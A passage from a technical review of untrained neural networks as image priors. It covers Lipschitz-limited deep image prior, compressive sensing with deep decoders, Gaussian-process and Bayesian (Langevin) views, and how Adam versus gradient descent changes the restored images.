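where ‖w‖ is the spectral norm and λ is the chosen limit.

Ordinary batch normalisation would undo this limit, because dividing each channel by its standard deviation cancels any rescaling of the weights. Shi and colleagues subtract each channel's mean but do not divide by its standard deviation.

With λ = 3, denoising quality rose and then fell, much as in the ordinary deep image prior. With λ = 2, it stayed near its peak until the end of the run, and with λ = 1, the network could not reproduce even the coarse picture well. Small changes in λ matter because the limits multiply across layers, so five layers allow total stretching factors of 243, 32 and 1 respectively.

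Their five-band measure, the ratio of the output's Fourier magnitudes to those of the noisy target, shows which frequency bands the limit suppressed. In ordinary fits, PSNR peaked when the ratio was close to 1 in the lowest band and still well below 1 in the highest. PSNR then fell as the ratios in the higher bands caught up with the lowest. With λ = 2, they never caught up. Because the measure uses only magnitudes and compares them with the noisy target, it can't separate real texture from noise within a band.

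The complete method also uses adjustable Gaussian upsampling and an automatic rule that ends the run once the output's sharpness settles. On the 68 photographs, the method scored 0.2 to 0.3 dB more than the deep image prior did at its best step, without using the clean images. The rule mainly saves time. In its worst denoising case, it ended the run after 3,896 steps at 30.98 dB, compared with 31.04 dB after 10,000 steps.

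A single limit, λ = 2, worked at noise levels from 15 to 50, so it needs less adjustment than a stopping time. It failed at level 100. According to Shi and colleagues, noise this strong can dominate even the low frequencies that the network must keep. (Bayesian sampling, which averages the outputs of many weight settings, is another way to avoid choosing a stopping time.)

### When many images fit exactly

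In denoising, only the noisy image fits the data exactly, so every over-parameterised network trained to an exact fit returns that image. In compressive sensing, which recovers an image x of n values from m < n linear measurements y = Ax, many images fit exactly, because adding any vector in the null space of A to an image leaves its measurements unchanged.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks*, took n/4 noiseless random measurements of an image and fitted an over-parameterised deep decoder to them until convergence. The output was close to the true image, even though the network could have produced any image, including a noisy one that also matched the measurements. Early stopping did not improve the result. The reconstruction was more accurate for a smooth image than for a photograph of grass.

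The linear generator x = Jc from the previous section shows why. Each step of gradient descent adds

η(AJ)ᵀ(y − AJc)

to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a combination of the rows of AJ. Any other exact fit differs from the final weights c by some vector d with AJd = 0. Such a vector is perpendicular to every row, so by Pythagoras the other fit has squared length ‖c‖² + ‖d‖². Gradient descent therefore finds the shortest weights that fit the data.

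Short weights mean smooth images. Producing an amount a of pattern w_i requires weights of length a/σ_i, so among all images with Ax = y, gradient descent selects the one that minimises

Σ_i ⟨w_i, x⟩²/σ_i².

This works like the explicit regulariser R from the background section and gives a low penalty to patterns with large singular values. In a generator with fixed smoothing filters, those are the smooth patterns.

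The linear theorem bounds the reconstruction error:

‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ C (Σ_i ⟨w_i, x⟩²/σ_i²) Σ_{i>2m/3} σ_i²,

where x is now the true image, x̂ the reconstruction and C a fixed constant. The first factor is the penalty of the true image. The second is small if the singular values fall quickly. Suppose there are 300 measurements, each σ_i² is 90% of the one before, and the image consists of the first 100 patterns. The bound is then C times 0.03% of the image's energy. If J is the identity matrix, the shortest solution keeps only the part of the image that A detects, which for n/4 random measurements is a quarter of its energy on average. Gradient descent alone is not enough, because the architecture has to supply the falling singular values.

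Heckel and Soltanolkotabi extend the result to a two-layer generator, which again must be extremely wide. To keep the extra relative error to ξ², the number of channels must be at least a constant times m/ξ⁸. They also tested a more practical case, reconstructing an MRI scan from an eighth of the usual measurements. Stopping at the best time, after about 2,000 steps, gave only a marginally better result than running to convergence.

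MRI scanners, however, measure some of an image's Fourier frequencies and skip others, rather than taking random Gaussian measurements. *Analysis of Deep Image Prior and Exploiting Self-Guidance for Image Reconstruction* (Liang, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the simplest generators can fail on such measurements. If the network's patterns are pure waves, the correction to each wave depends only on that wave's measurement, so any wave the scanner skipped stays at its starting value. In the paper's one-dimensional test, the deep decoder's score quickly levelled off, but the decoder recovered little of the missing content. A wavelet-based U-Net recovered more, but its error rose again later in the run. A flat curve at the end of a fit is therefore not by itself evidence of a good reconstruction.

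With larger networks, long training can degrade the reconstruction even when the measurements contain no noise. Alkhouri and colleagues reconstructed a knee scan from a quarter of the measurements and got the best result after 240 steps. By step 5,000, the output contained spurious frequencies that the data could not correct because they lay in the null space of the measurement operator. *Tada-DIP* (2025) lists both this kind of artefact and fitted noise as reasons why long runs go wrong.

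Liang and colleagues avoided the decline with self-guided deep image prior, which updates the input code during the fit and penalises differences between the code and the output. On brain scans with a quarter of the measurements, it scored 34.1 dB, compared with 30.7 dB for the ordinary method. Because it adds an explicit penalty, we can learn less from it about what the architecture contributes.

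### What still depends on the optimiser

The compressive-sensing result does not need early stopping, but it relies heavily on gradient descent. In the two-pixel toy generator, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data and sets the missing pixel to 8. Adam, the usual choice in practice, sets it to 5.

The solution also depends on the starting weights. If the toy starts at a = 0 and b = 4, gradient descent ends at a = 1.8 and b = 4.6, the exact fit closest to that start, and the missing pixel becomes 0.8. Alkhouri and colleagues present a related theorem for images written as a matrix product UUᵀ. Under certain conditions on the measurements, gradient descent with vanishingly small steps is biased towards images built from a few simple patterns. The theorem holds only in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero.

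The deep decoder's noise bound, by contrast, covers every choice of weights, so no optimiser can make the network fit more noise than the bound allows, although a poor one may fit less of the picture. Heckel and Hand mention that plain gradient descent gave results comparable to Adam's. A limit on the Lipschitz constants should work similarly, because it applies to the weights whatever procedure adjusts them, and Shi and colleagues state that their method works with both optimisers. In the sparse networks, the mask limits what any optimiser can produce once it is fixed, but the mask itself comes from gradient descent.

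Long experiments alone cannot establish this kind of independence. Alkhouri and colleagues computed the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network with 15 hidden layers and found that its largest eigenvalue was more than 10¹⁰ times its smallest. In the linear model, gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰ times as many steps to fit the slowest pattern as the fastest. A network that still resists noise after 40,000 steps may be unable to fit it or may be fitting it very slowly, and a faster optimiser could show which.

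Limiting the range of images a network can produce also helps less when measurements are scarce. An eightfold reduction leaves 98,304 measurements of a 512 × 512 colour image, slightly fewer than the 100,224 weights of the larger deep decoder. Several weight settings could then fit the data exactly while producing different images, and the optimiser and starting weights would again determine which one is found.

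## Random weights as a statistical prior over images

A Bayesian treatment of an untrained generator uses its random weights to define a probability distribution over images. It averages the images from different weight settings rather than picking a single setting, and gives more influence to settings that better explain the measurement. In principle, it then needs an assumption about the noise instead of a stopping time.

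### From random weights to random images

If we repeatedly draw a generator's weights at random and compute the output, the outputs are samples from a probability distribution over images that exists before any measurement. In the two-pixel toy generator with standard normal weights, each pixel has variance 10 and the two pixels have covariance 8. Their correlation is therefore 0.8, which is why the missing pixel averaged 8 when the visible one was 10.

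For a generator x = Jc with standard normal weights c, the covariance of the random images is JJᵀ, the same matrix that sets the speeds of gradient descent. In a real network, the covariance differs from the matrix that sets those speeds, which is the neural tangent kernel. The covariance describes how the output varies when all the weights are redrawn, while the kernel describes how it moves when the weights change slightly.

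A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of positions have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean and covariance function K(t1, t2) define it completely. If K falls slowly with distance, typical draws are smooth, and if K is zero for all distinct positions, the draws are white noise. The process is stationary if its mean is the same everywhere and K depends only on the offset r between two positions.

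Wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes because each output is a sum of many independent contributions, so the central limit theorem applies. According to *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024), Radford Neal proved this in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer and weights of bounded variance. Most later work compared a network's outputs for different inputs. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) instead calculated how the pixels of a single output vary together.

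### The covariance of a convolutional generator

Their basic block is a convolution, a nonlinear function h and a second convolution:

z = Σ_k v_k h(X ∗ u_k), with k running from 1 to H.

X is the code, the u_k are H random filters, and the v_k are random weights whose variance σ_v² shrinks as 1/H. As H grows, z approaches a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

K_z(t1, t2) = Hσ_v² E[h(u · x(t1)) h(u · x(t2))],

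where x(t) is the window of the code under the filter at position t.

For ReLU, this expectation depends only on the lengths of the two windows and the angle between them. When the code has many channels, the law of large numbers fixes both. The dot product of the windows multiplies pairs of values that sit under the same filter weight, and the values in each pair are always r apart. The output's covariance at offset r therefore depends only on the code's variance and the code's covariance at the same offset.

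The overlap between neighbouring windows makes no difference, because a code value in both windows is multiplied by a different filter weight in each. These weights are independent with mean zero, so the value's contribution averages out.

If ρ is the correlation between two pixels before the block, the correlation after it is

ρ′ = (1/π) [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ].

For white noise, ρ = 0 at every nonzero offset, so the first block gives 1/π ≈ 0.318. Putting this back into the formula gives (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.49 for the second block. The next three blocks give 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74. These values are the same for adjacent pixels and for pixels in opposite corners.

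The correlation arises because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Every channel therefore has a positive average, and the next layer, which uses the same weights at every position, turns these averages into a common brightness for the whole image. With the error function erf, a smooth step from −1 to 1, positive and negative values cancel. The rule becomes ρ′ = (2/π) arcsin ρ, so white noise stays white noise. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) similarly reports that the correlation between positions increases with depth in ReLU layers but decreases in layers that keep only the sign.

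If every pair of pixels in an image has the same correlation, the image is a random grey level plus independent noise at each pixel. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change the distribution, so this prior gives a photograph and its shuffled copy the same probability. Its best guess for a missing pixel is close to the average of the known pixels, wherever the missing one lies. The earlier permutation argument led to the same conclusion for networks with 1 × 1 filters. In the wide limit, the conclusion also holds for networks with 3 × 3 filters, which helps explain why their bias towards smooth images faded as they got wider.

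### Where nearness comes from

In this limit, only the code or upsampling can make nearby pixels more alike than distant ones. Doubling the length of a row of white noise by linear interpolation makes each new value the average of its two neighbours. Its correlation with either neighbour is 0.71, while values three or more positions apart remain uncorrelated. A ReLU block with 1 × 1 filters raises the correlation between neighbours to 0.76 and the correlation between the more distant values from 0 to 0.32. The prior now favours images in which neighbouring pixels are similar.

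Cheng and colleagues measured these effects by sampling many random one-dimensional networks. Blurring the code or adding layers made the correlations reach further. The correlations also reached further in networks with downsampling and upsampling, even when the code was white noise.

Ordinary upsampling breaks the theorem's assumption that the process is stationary. In the example, the interpolated values have half the variance of the original ones. Cheng and colleagues note that only a band-limited filter preserves stationarity, which rules out the nearest-neighbour and bilinear filters used in most generators. The exact result therefore applies better to networks that don't treat nearby pixels as related than to the networks people use.

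### What the limit assumes

The theorem also assumes that the code has mean zero, and it takes the number of code channels to infinity first, then the number of filters. The deep image prior's default code has a positive mean, so the recursion would start at 0.75 instead of 0, still with the same value at every distance.

That convolution does not favour smooth images in the wide limit depends on the usual choice of independent random weights within each filter. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found strong correlations between neighbouring filter weights in trained image classifiers. If random filters were drawn with such correlations, outputs with overlapping windows would be correlated, and convolution would favour smooth images even in the wide limit. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) found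 a related effect in classifiers, where the limiting process without pooling layers is the same whether or not the network shares its filters across positions.

Every layer also has to be wide. *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* (Kozdoba and Mannor, 2026) studies a different construction, in which each layer is a Gaussian process with a limited number of outputs. As the number of layers grows, the distribution collapses to constant functions if the kernel bandwidth is above a certain threshold, and converges to a non-Gaussian limit if it is below.

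The Gaussian process approximation seems good for small generators of moderate width. Cheng and colleagues found that random images from a two-level U-Net with 256 channels per layer looked nearly identical to samples from the matching Gaussian process. On a 64 × 64 inpainting task, the network's PSNR approached that of the Gaussian process as the channels increased from 16 to 512. The network's covariance also gave better inpainting results than a standard bell-shaped covariance with a length scale fitted to the known pixels. They attribute this to the longer tail of the network's covariance, which links pixels further apart. They leave open whether deeper networks, once fitted to data, match their limit as closely.

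### A noise model in place of a stopping time

Suppose the noise has variance ν² per pixel. Bayes' rule gives the weights the posterior distribution

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) exp(−‖y − f_θ(z)‖² / (2ν²)),

where p(θ) is the distribution of the random weights. The restored image is the average of f_θ(z) over this distribution.

For a Gaussian process, the average has a simple form. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are patterns in the image, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance that the prior gives to a pattern. The posterior mean keeps a fraction

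λ / (λ + ν²)

of the amount of that pattern in the noisy image. It keeps 99% of a pattern whose prior variance is a hundred times the noise variance, and 1% of a pattern whose prior variance is a hundredth of it.

Stopping at the best time for a single pattern gave the same fraction, but with the picture's actual energy in place of λ. The posterior mean gives each pattern its own fraction, and the formula does not depend on the number of steps.

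The posterior mean depends on the noise level ν², and assuming too small a value leaves noise in the restored image. The architecture and the weight distribution determine the eigenvalues, so the restoration is good only if those eigenvalues suit the image. The posterior mean is also a fixed linear filter of the noisy image, so it is open to the objection that low-pass filtering cannot explain how well untrained networks restore images.

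### Sampling the weights with noisy gradient steps

The exact calculation needs a covariance between every pair of pixels, which takes 233 GB for a 500 × 500 image. Cheng and colleagues therefore sampled the weights of an ordinary generator with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. Each step changes the weights by

Δθ = (ε/2) [∇ log p(y | θ) + ∇ log p(θ)] + noise of variance ε.

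The first gradient reduces the misfit and the second pulls the weights towards zero, which is ordinary weight decay. The noise keeps the weights moving among settings that are plausible under the posterior, so they don't settle at the best fit. One discards the early steps, called the burn-in, and averages the later outputs.

On standard test images, this average scored higher than all the early-stopped fits. The scores are average PSNR in decibels.

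| Method | Denoising, noise level 25 | Inpainting, half the pixels missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped gradient descent | 28.08 | 31.23 |
| with averaged outputs | 29.10 | 31.34 |
| with noise added to the code | 28.81 | 33.21 |
| with both | 30.33 | 33.77 |
| Langevin sampling | 30.81 | 34.51 |

Cheng and colleagues chose the stopping steps using the clean images, so the comparison favours early stopping. CBM3D was still ahead in denoising, at 31.68 dB. In inpainting, one picture of a house accounts for more than a third of the sampler's lead over the best early-stopped variant. That variant's score on the picture varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 dB.

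The sampler's misfit levelled off near the noise level instead of falling to zero, as it should if a noise model has replaced the stopping time. The architecture stayed the same, so this experiment suggests that overfitting comes from searching for a single best fit, and that having two million weights does not make it unavoidable.

The sampler also produces uncertainty estimates, which were low in holes surrounded by uniform areas such as sky and higher near the edges of objects. This fits poorly with the Gaussian limit, because uncertainty in a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance depends on where the known pixels are and not on their values. Unless the shapes of the holes explain the difference, the full-size generator behaved in a way that its stationary limit cannot.

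When Cheng and colleagues used weight decay without the noise, the network still overfitted. This would be surprising in a linear generator, where the most probable weights already give the posterior mean. Normalisation may have cancelled the shrinking of the weights, as it would cancel a limit on their size, or the weight decay may have been too weak.

### Later tests of the sampler

Laves, Tölle and Ortmaier (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Denoising with Bayesian Deep Image Prior*, could not reproduce the protection against overfitting reported for Langevin sampling. They denoised a retinal scan, an ultrasound image and a chest X-ray. After 50,000 steps, Langevin sampling scored between 23.5 and 23.8 dB, almost the same as the ordinary deep image prior. With early stopping, it reached 29.8 to 31.0 dB. Their implementation used Adam, which departs from the theory, but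 they saw the same overfitting when they ran the original code.

In *Self-Validation*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) compared Langevin sampling with their own stopping rule on nine standard pictures, with stronger noise than in the original experiments. Their rule trains a second network to reproduce recent outputs and stops when that network's error is lowest. It averaged 26.6 dB, while Langevin sampling ended at 20.2 dB on average. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the Bayesian version still overfits in practice, especially at high noise levels, and add their running-variance rule to it.

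Part of the problem is that the method samples the posterior only approximately. Consider a single weight whose posterior is Gaussian with variance V. With a constant step size ε, the updates settle at a variance of

V / (1 − ε/(4V)),

which is a third too large when ε = V, and they diverge when ε reaches 4V. With many weights, the direction with the smallest V limits the step size. If another direction has a variance 10,000 times as large, then with ε equal to the smallest V, 37% of its starting value remains after 20,000 steps. Until such directions settle, the result depends on the starting weights and the length of the run, just as in early stopping.

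The theory deals with this by shrinking the step size towards zero, slowly enough that the step sizes still sum to infinity. According to *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015), users commonly stop shrinking it at some point. Brosse and Moulines (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, show that with a constant step size and a large dataset the method behaves much like ordinary SGD. They attribute this to the random error from estimating gradients on a few examples at a time. That error does not arise when the data are a single image, so their result doesn't carry over directly.

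Laves and colleagues found that multiplying the step size by 0.999 at every step prevented overfitting. A factor of 0.9999 let the network fit the noise, and a factor of 0.99 gave a poor reconstruction. These schedules add up to about 1,000, 10,000 and 100 full-size steps respectively, so choosing the factor is much like choosing when to stop, as they conclude.

They had more success with dropout, which sets a random 30% of a layer's values to zero and also approximates the posterior. Averaging 25 such outputs gave 29.7 to 31.2 dB after 50,000 steps, with no early stopping. This supports the Bayesian idea more than the Langevin results do, although dropout changes the network during the fit and may limit how much noise it can reproduce. Their version also estimated the noise in each pixel, which had raised the Langevin scores by about a decibel.

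### Edges and the choice of weight distribution

Even exact sampling would not fix the weaknesses of the prior. A stationary Gaussian process gives every region the same expected amount of detail, but photographs combine flat areas with sharp edges. *Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Image Reconstruction* (Latz, Teckentrup and Urbainczyk, 2025) illustrates this with noisy samples of a step function. With a length scale of 0.03, the reconstruction follows the jump but also fits the noise in the flat parts, while a length scale of 0.3 removes the noise but smears the jump.

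Their remedy is a second Gaussian process that sets the length scale of the first at each position. They reconstructed 128 × 128 images from a sixteenth of the pixels. On two images made of simple shapes, the two-layer model beat the stationary one at every length scale they tried. On a more complex image it did no better than a stationary model with a well-chosen length scale, because the measurements held too little information to locate the fine detail.

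One can also keep the network and change the distribution of its weights. The Gaussian limit requires weights of finite variance. *Bayesian neural network priors for edge-preserving inversion* (2021) draws the weights from heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, which produce very large values far more often than a Gaussian does. The resulting random images appear to contain sudden jumps, even at finite width.

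Even with the architecture fixed, the distribution of the weights affects how plausible sharp edges are. A single unit of a coordinate network, a tanh(w(x − ξ)), changes from −a to a around the position ξ, and a larger weight w makes the change sharper. If w has a standard normal distribution, its density at 10 is e⁵⁰ times lower than at 0. If w has a standard Cauchy distribution, the density is only 101 times lower, so a few sharp edges remain plausible.

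Habscheid and Glaubitz (2026), in *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors*, tested this on 50 noisy measurements of a signal with jumps. For each prior, they fitted 50 coordinate networks from different random starts. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the networks' average output oscillated around the jumps, and their outputs were very similar even where they were visibly wrong. With a Cauchy prior and a standard initialisation, the networks recovered the jumps but hardly differed from one another. When the same networks were instead initialised with random draws from the Cauchy prior, their average output was inaccurate and oscillated strongly.

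Habscheid and Glaubitz's own prior gives each unit's weights and bias a shared random variance, where the bias is the constant that positions the jump. It was less sensitive to the starting weights and placed jumps across the whole signal, whereas earlier heavy-tailed priors had concentrated them near the centre. But the researchers search for the most probable weights from each start and leave sampling the posterior for future work. They acknowledge that the spread between their networks mixes real uncertainty with randomness from the optimisation.

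## How much depends on the optimiser

Most theories of untrained generators assume plain gradient descent, but almost everyone who restores images with them uses Adam. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, fitted the same networks with both. With random noise as the input, an encoder-decoder reached 29.2 dB with Adam and 15.0 dB with gradient descent. This gap is the strongest evidence against the view that architecture alone explains the deep image prior, but it is hard to reconcile with other experiments, in which gradient descent works well on similar networks.

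### Gradient descent as repeated filtering

A non-local filter cleans a pixel by averaging it with pixels that have similar surroundings, wherever in the image they are. In non-local means, the weight of pixel j in cleaning pixel i is

W(i, j) = exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖² / h²),

where y_i is the patch of the noisy image around pixel i and h sets how strict the comparison is. (The method also rescales the weights for each pixel so that they sum to 1.) One window of a building can help to clean the others, and edges stay fairly sharp because the filter averages them mainly with matching edges.

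A single pass removes some detail along with the noise. A procedure called twicing restores it gradually, by filtering whatever the current output x(t) still lacks and adding the result:

x(t+1) = x(t) + W(y − x(t)).

Gradient descent on a very wide generator has the same form. Each step adds ηK(y − x(t)), and the neural tangent kernel K hardly changes during the fit. Tachella and colleagues therefore treat such a network as a non-local filter with W = ηK. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the filter weights are proportional to

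‖z_i‖ ‖z_j‖ (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / π,

where z_i is the patch of the network's input around pixel i and φ is the angle between the two patches. If the patches have length 1, the formula gives 1 for identical patches, 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

The formula compares patches of the input, which in the deep image prior is random noise, so the filter cannot depend on the photograph. Any two patches of noise differ by about the same amount. In a deep network without upsampling, the filter for each pixel therefore gives all other pixels the same weight, about a quarter of the weight it gives the pixel itself. On a 512 × 512 image, gradient descent with this filter would fit the average brightness about 87,000 times as fast as any other pattern, and would fit the rest of the picture and its noise at the same speed.

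Upsampling improves the kernel by turning it into a low-pass filter, but the filter still blurs every photograph in the same way. Tachella and colleagues argue that such a filter cannot explain the quality of the deep image prior, contrary to earlier accounts by Cheng and colleagues and by Heckel and Soltanolkotabi.

The limitation disappears if the noisy photograph is the network's input as well as its target. The kernel then compares patches of the photograph, much like non-local means.

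### How Adam changes the filter

Because Adam rescales the step of each weight separately, each step changes the output (if we leave out momentum) by approximately

η J H Jᵀ (y − x(t)),

where H is a diagonal matrix with one rescaling factor per weight. These factors depend on the gradients, and the gradients depend on the target.

Adam also moves the hidden layers further than gradient descent does. A hidden layer with c channels has of order c² weights. Under gradient descent, each weight moves a distance of order c^(−3/2), so together they move a distance of order √(c² × c⁻³) = c^(−1/2), which tends to zero as the network widens. Under Adam, each weight moves a distance of order 1/c, so together they move a distance of order √(c² × c⁻²) = 1, whatever the width. The Jacobian therefore keeps changing even in a very wide network, and the straight-line approximation fails.

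These movements bring information about the photograph into the network. A hidden layer's correction at each pixel comes from the remaining error in the surrounding patch, so pixels with similar surroundings in the target tend to receive related corrections. In a wide network, these corrections are too small to matter under gradient descent, but under Adam they change the hidden values, which determine how the filter compares pixels. A filter that started from pure noise can therefore come to depend on similarities within the photograph.

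Tachella and colleagues derive how the corrections depend on the target, but they consider a general analysis of Adam intractable because the result depends on the step size. As a check, they examined the main patterns in the last hidden layer after 500 steps. With a noise input and gradient descent, these patterns carried no information about the photograph, but with Adam they showed features of it.

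### The same networks with two optimisers

The main experiment used nine colour images with noise of standard deviation 25. There were three networks:

- a one-hidden-layer network with 11 × 11 filters, 512 channels and no upsampling;
- an encoder-decoder with three downsampling and three upsampling stages, 3 × 3 filters and 128 channels;
- a U-Net, which is the same encoder-decoder with skip connections.

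Each network received either random noise or the noisy image as its input. Gradient descent ran without momentum. Tachella and colleagues ran every fit until PSNR stopped improving or the run reached a million steps, then used the clean image to pick the best output. The scores are average PSNR in decibels.

| Network | Noise input, Adam | Noise input, gradient descent | Image input, Adam | Image input, gradient descent |
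|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 19.6 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| U-Net | 28.3 | 16.5 | 28.1 | 27.1 |
| Encoder-decoder | 29.2 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 |

With a noise input, all three networks trained by gradient descent scored well below the noisy images themselves, which score 20.2 dB. A uniform image with the right average brightness scores about 14 dB if the clean image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 50, so the networks had recovered little beyond the coarsest shading. With the image as input, gradient descent came within 2.5 dB of Adam on the encoder-decoder and matched it on the one-layer network.

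For the one-layer network, Tachella and colleagues also calculated the filter of the infinitely wide version directly and applied it without fitting any weights. With the image as input, it scored 28.3 dB and took about 3 seconds per image, compared with 806 seconds for the encoder-decoder with Adam. It gave the best result on "Baboon", where the texture resembles noise. The filter depends on the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and the noisy image, but not on Adam. A user still has to decide how many times to apply it.

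Architecture also matters a great deal under Adam. With a noise input, the network with one hidden layer and no upsampling scored 19.6 dB, the U-Net 28.3 dB and the encoder-decoder 29.2 dB. The U-Net differs from the encoder-decoder only in its skip connections, which lowered its score by 0.9 dB. The one-layer network differs from the other two in depth, filter size, upsampling and number of weights, so the gap of about 9 dB can't be attributed to any one of these from this experiment.

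Tachella and colleagues tested whether Adam's advantage disappears in wider networks. They varied the number of channels in the encoder-decoder, using a noise input and a picture of a house. Adam's score rose with width. As channels were added, the total movement of the hidden weights stayed about constant under Adam and shrank under gradient descent, as the calculation above predicts.

### Where gradient descent succeeds

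The deep decoder also starts from random numbers, yet Heckel and Hand found gradient descent and Adam comparable on it. They give no scores, so the results could differ by a decibel or two, but a difference of fourteen decibels would be too large to call "comparable".

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi also used plain gradient descent when they found that networks with fixed smoothing filters fit images much sooner than noise. They measured ‖Jᵀy‖ at the random start, for photographs and for noise of equal energy. If we ignore the network's initial output, the first small step of gradient descent reduces the misfit in proportion to the square of this norm. The norm was clearly larger for photographs in both the deep decoder and the deep image prior. The starting kernel of the deep image prior therefore favours photographs in general, although it cannot depend on the particular photograph. These tests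 measured fitting speed, which is weaker evidence than a denoising score.

A third case uses Ulyanov and colleagues' own denoising network. In *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization*, You, Zhu and colleagues (2020) restored photographs in which some pixels had turned black or white. They modelled the damaged image as the network's output plus a second adjustable image, meant to absorb the damage, and fitted both by gradient descent for 150,000 steps. With the same settings throughout, the result had a higher PSNR than the deep image prior at its best step, on four test images and at four levels of damage. Gradient descent did get the network to produce a detailed photograph, but the second image helped remove the damage, so this does not show that gradient descent alone denoises.

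Cheng and colleagues' results may directly contradict the 15.0 dB result. They label the early-stopped fits in their comparison "SGD", and the best variant, with noise added to the code and averaged outputs, scored 30.33 dB. If the label means plain gradient descent, then it did about 15 dB better here, although the added noise and the averaging account for some of the lead. But researchers in this field use such terms loosely. For example, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi write that the original deep image prior works by gradient descent, although Ulyanov and colleagues used Adam.

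### What could reconcile the results

The score of 15.0 dB is lower than the fixed-filter theory predicts for a complete run. In that theory, gradient descent ends by reproducing the noisy image, provided the network can produce it. The noisy image scores 20.2 dB, so the best output of a complete run must score at least that. It should score higher, because mild blurring improves most photographs at this noise level and a low-pass filter can be stopped at the best moment. The fits must have stalled or become very slow long before they were complete. With a noise input, gradient descent on the encoder-decoder ran for about 50,000 steps on average. On the one-layer network it had not converged after a million steps, which Tachella and colleagues attribute to an extremely uneven kernel.

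The explanations that follow are inferences, because none of these experiments isolates the cause.

Fixed upsampling cannot fully explain why gradient descent works on the deep decoder, because the encoder-decoder that scored 15.0 dB also has three bilinear upsampling layers. The encoder-decoder's trainable 3 × 3 filters and full-size noise input might weaken the effect of upsampling, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

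Normalisation seems a more likely cause. The deep decoder and the network that You and colleagues used both normalise each channel, whereas Tachella and colleagues left normalisation out. They report that this made little difference, and with Adam their encoder-decoder matched the published score of the deep image prior. But Adam may compensate for the lack of normalisation. Without normalisation, ReLU gives every channel a positive average, which makes uniform brightness by far the strongest pattern in the kernel. Gradient descent diverges if the step is too large for the strongest pattern, so the step must be tiny, which slows the fitting of all the others. Subtracting each channel's mean should reduce this imbalance.

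Normalisation also makes large steps safer. If a network divides a layer's output by its standard deviation, doubling the layer's weights leaves the image unchanged and halves the gradient. An overly large step tends to enlarge the weights, which weakens the steps that follow. Tachella and colleagues found that larger steps made their networks diverge, but You and colleagues used a step size of 1 for the network's weights, and *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery* (2022) used 5 for SGD on a U-Net, a hundred times its step size for Adam. Running the 15.0 dB encoder-decoder with and without normalisation, over a range of step sizes, would be a simple test of this explanation.

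The deep decoder's small size may also make it less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. It cannot reproduce most of the noise, so two optimisers that both come close to the best possible fit should give similar images. A large encoder-decoder can reproduce the noise, and its best output depends on the path the optimiser takes.

### Unequal step sizes as a hidden penalty

The appendix to You and colleagues' paper works out a simple case in which the optimiser's influence has an exact formula. Take a generator that is linear in its weights, start at zero, and give each weight θ_k its own fixed step size, proportional to s_k. Among all weights that fit the data exactly, gradient descent then finds those that minimise

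Σ θ_k² / s_k.

A weight with a large step size moves away from zero more easily, so the hidden penalty on it is smaller.

This formula accounts for both results from the two-pixel toy generator in the background section. Gradient descent minimises a² + b², which sets the missing pixel to 8. Adam effectively triples the step size for b, so it minimises a² + b²/3, which sets the missing pixel to 5.

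Changing the network can have the same effect. If we multiply b by √3 in the toy example, so that the pixels are 3a + √3b and 3a − √3b, plain gradient descent with equal step sizes also sets the missing pixel to 5. In a linear generator, the path of the output depends on the step sizes S and the Jacobian J only through the product JSJᵀ, so we cannot tell from the images alone whether the network or the optimiser was changed.

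Chong You and colleagues deliberately use unequal step sizes. Their method for restoring damaged photographs updates the pixel values meant to absorb the damage with steps 500 times as large as those for the network's weights. They prove, under restrictive conditions, that the ratio of the two step sizes acts as the inverse of an explicit penalty weight in a simpler version where a product of matrices replaces the network. They have only experimental evidence for the image network.

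Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, describe a similar exchange between architecture and optimiser in nonlinear networks. A method called Power-propagation replaces each weight θ by a power of another number, for instance θ = φ|φ|, and fits φ instead. Weights near zero then move very slowly, so many of them tend to stay there. For small steps, multiplying each weight's step by 4|θ| in the original network gives the same path. Pascanu and colleagues speak informally of a "duality" between architecture and optimiser, but say that establishing one would take considerably more work.

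### Muon and other optimisers in trained networks

Experiments on networks trained on datasets also show that different optimisers reach different solutions, even when each solution fits the training data. Muon, a recent optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the matrix's update into perpendicular components and gives them all the same size, so weak components advance as fast as strong ones.

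*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon on a two-layer linear network with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the data one after another, strongest first, and takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of strength s. Simplified Muon learns all the components simultaneously, each in time proportional to √s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

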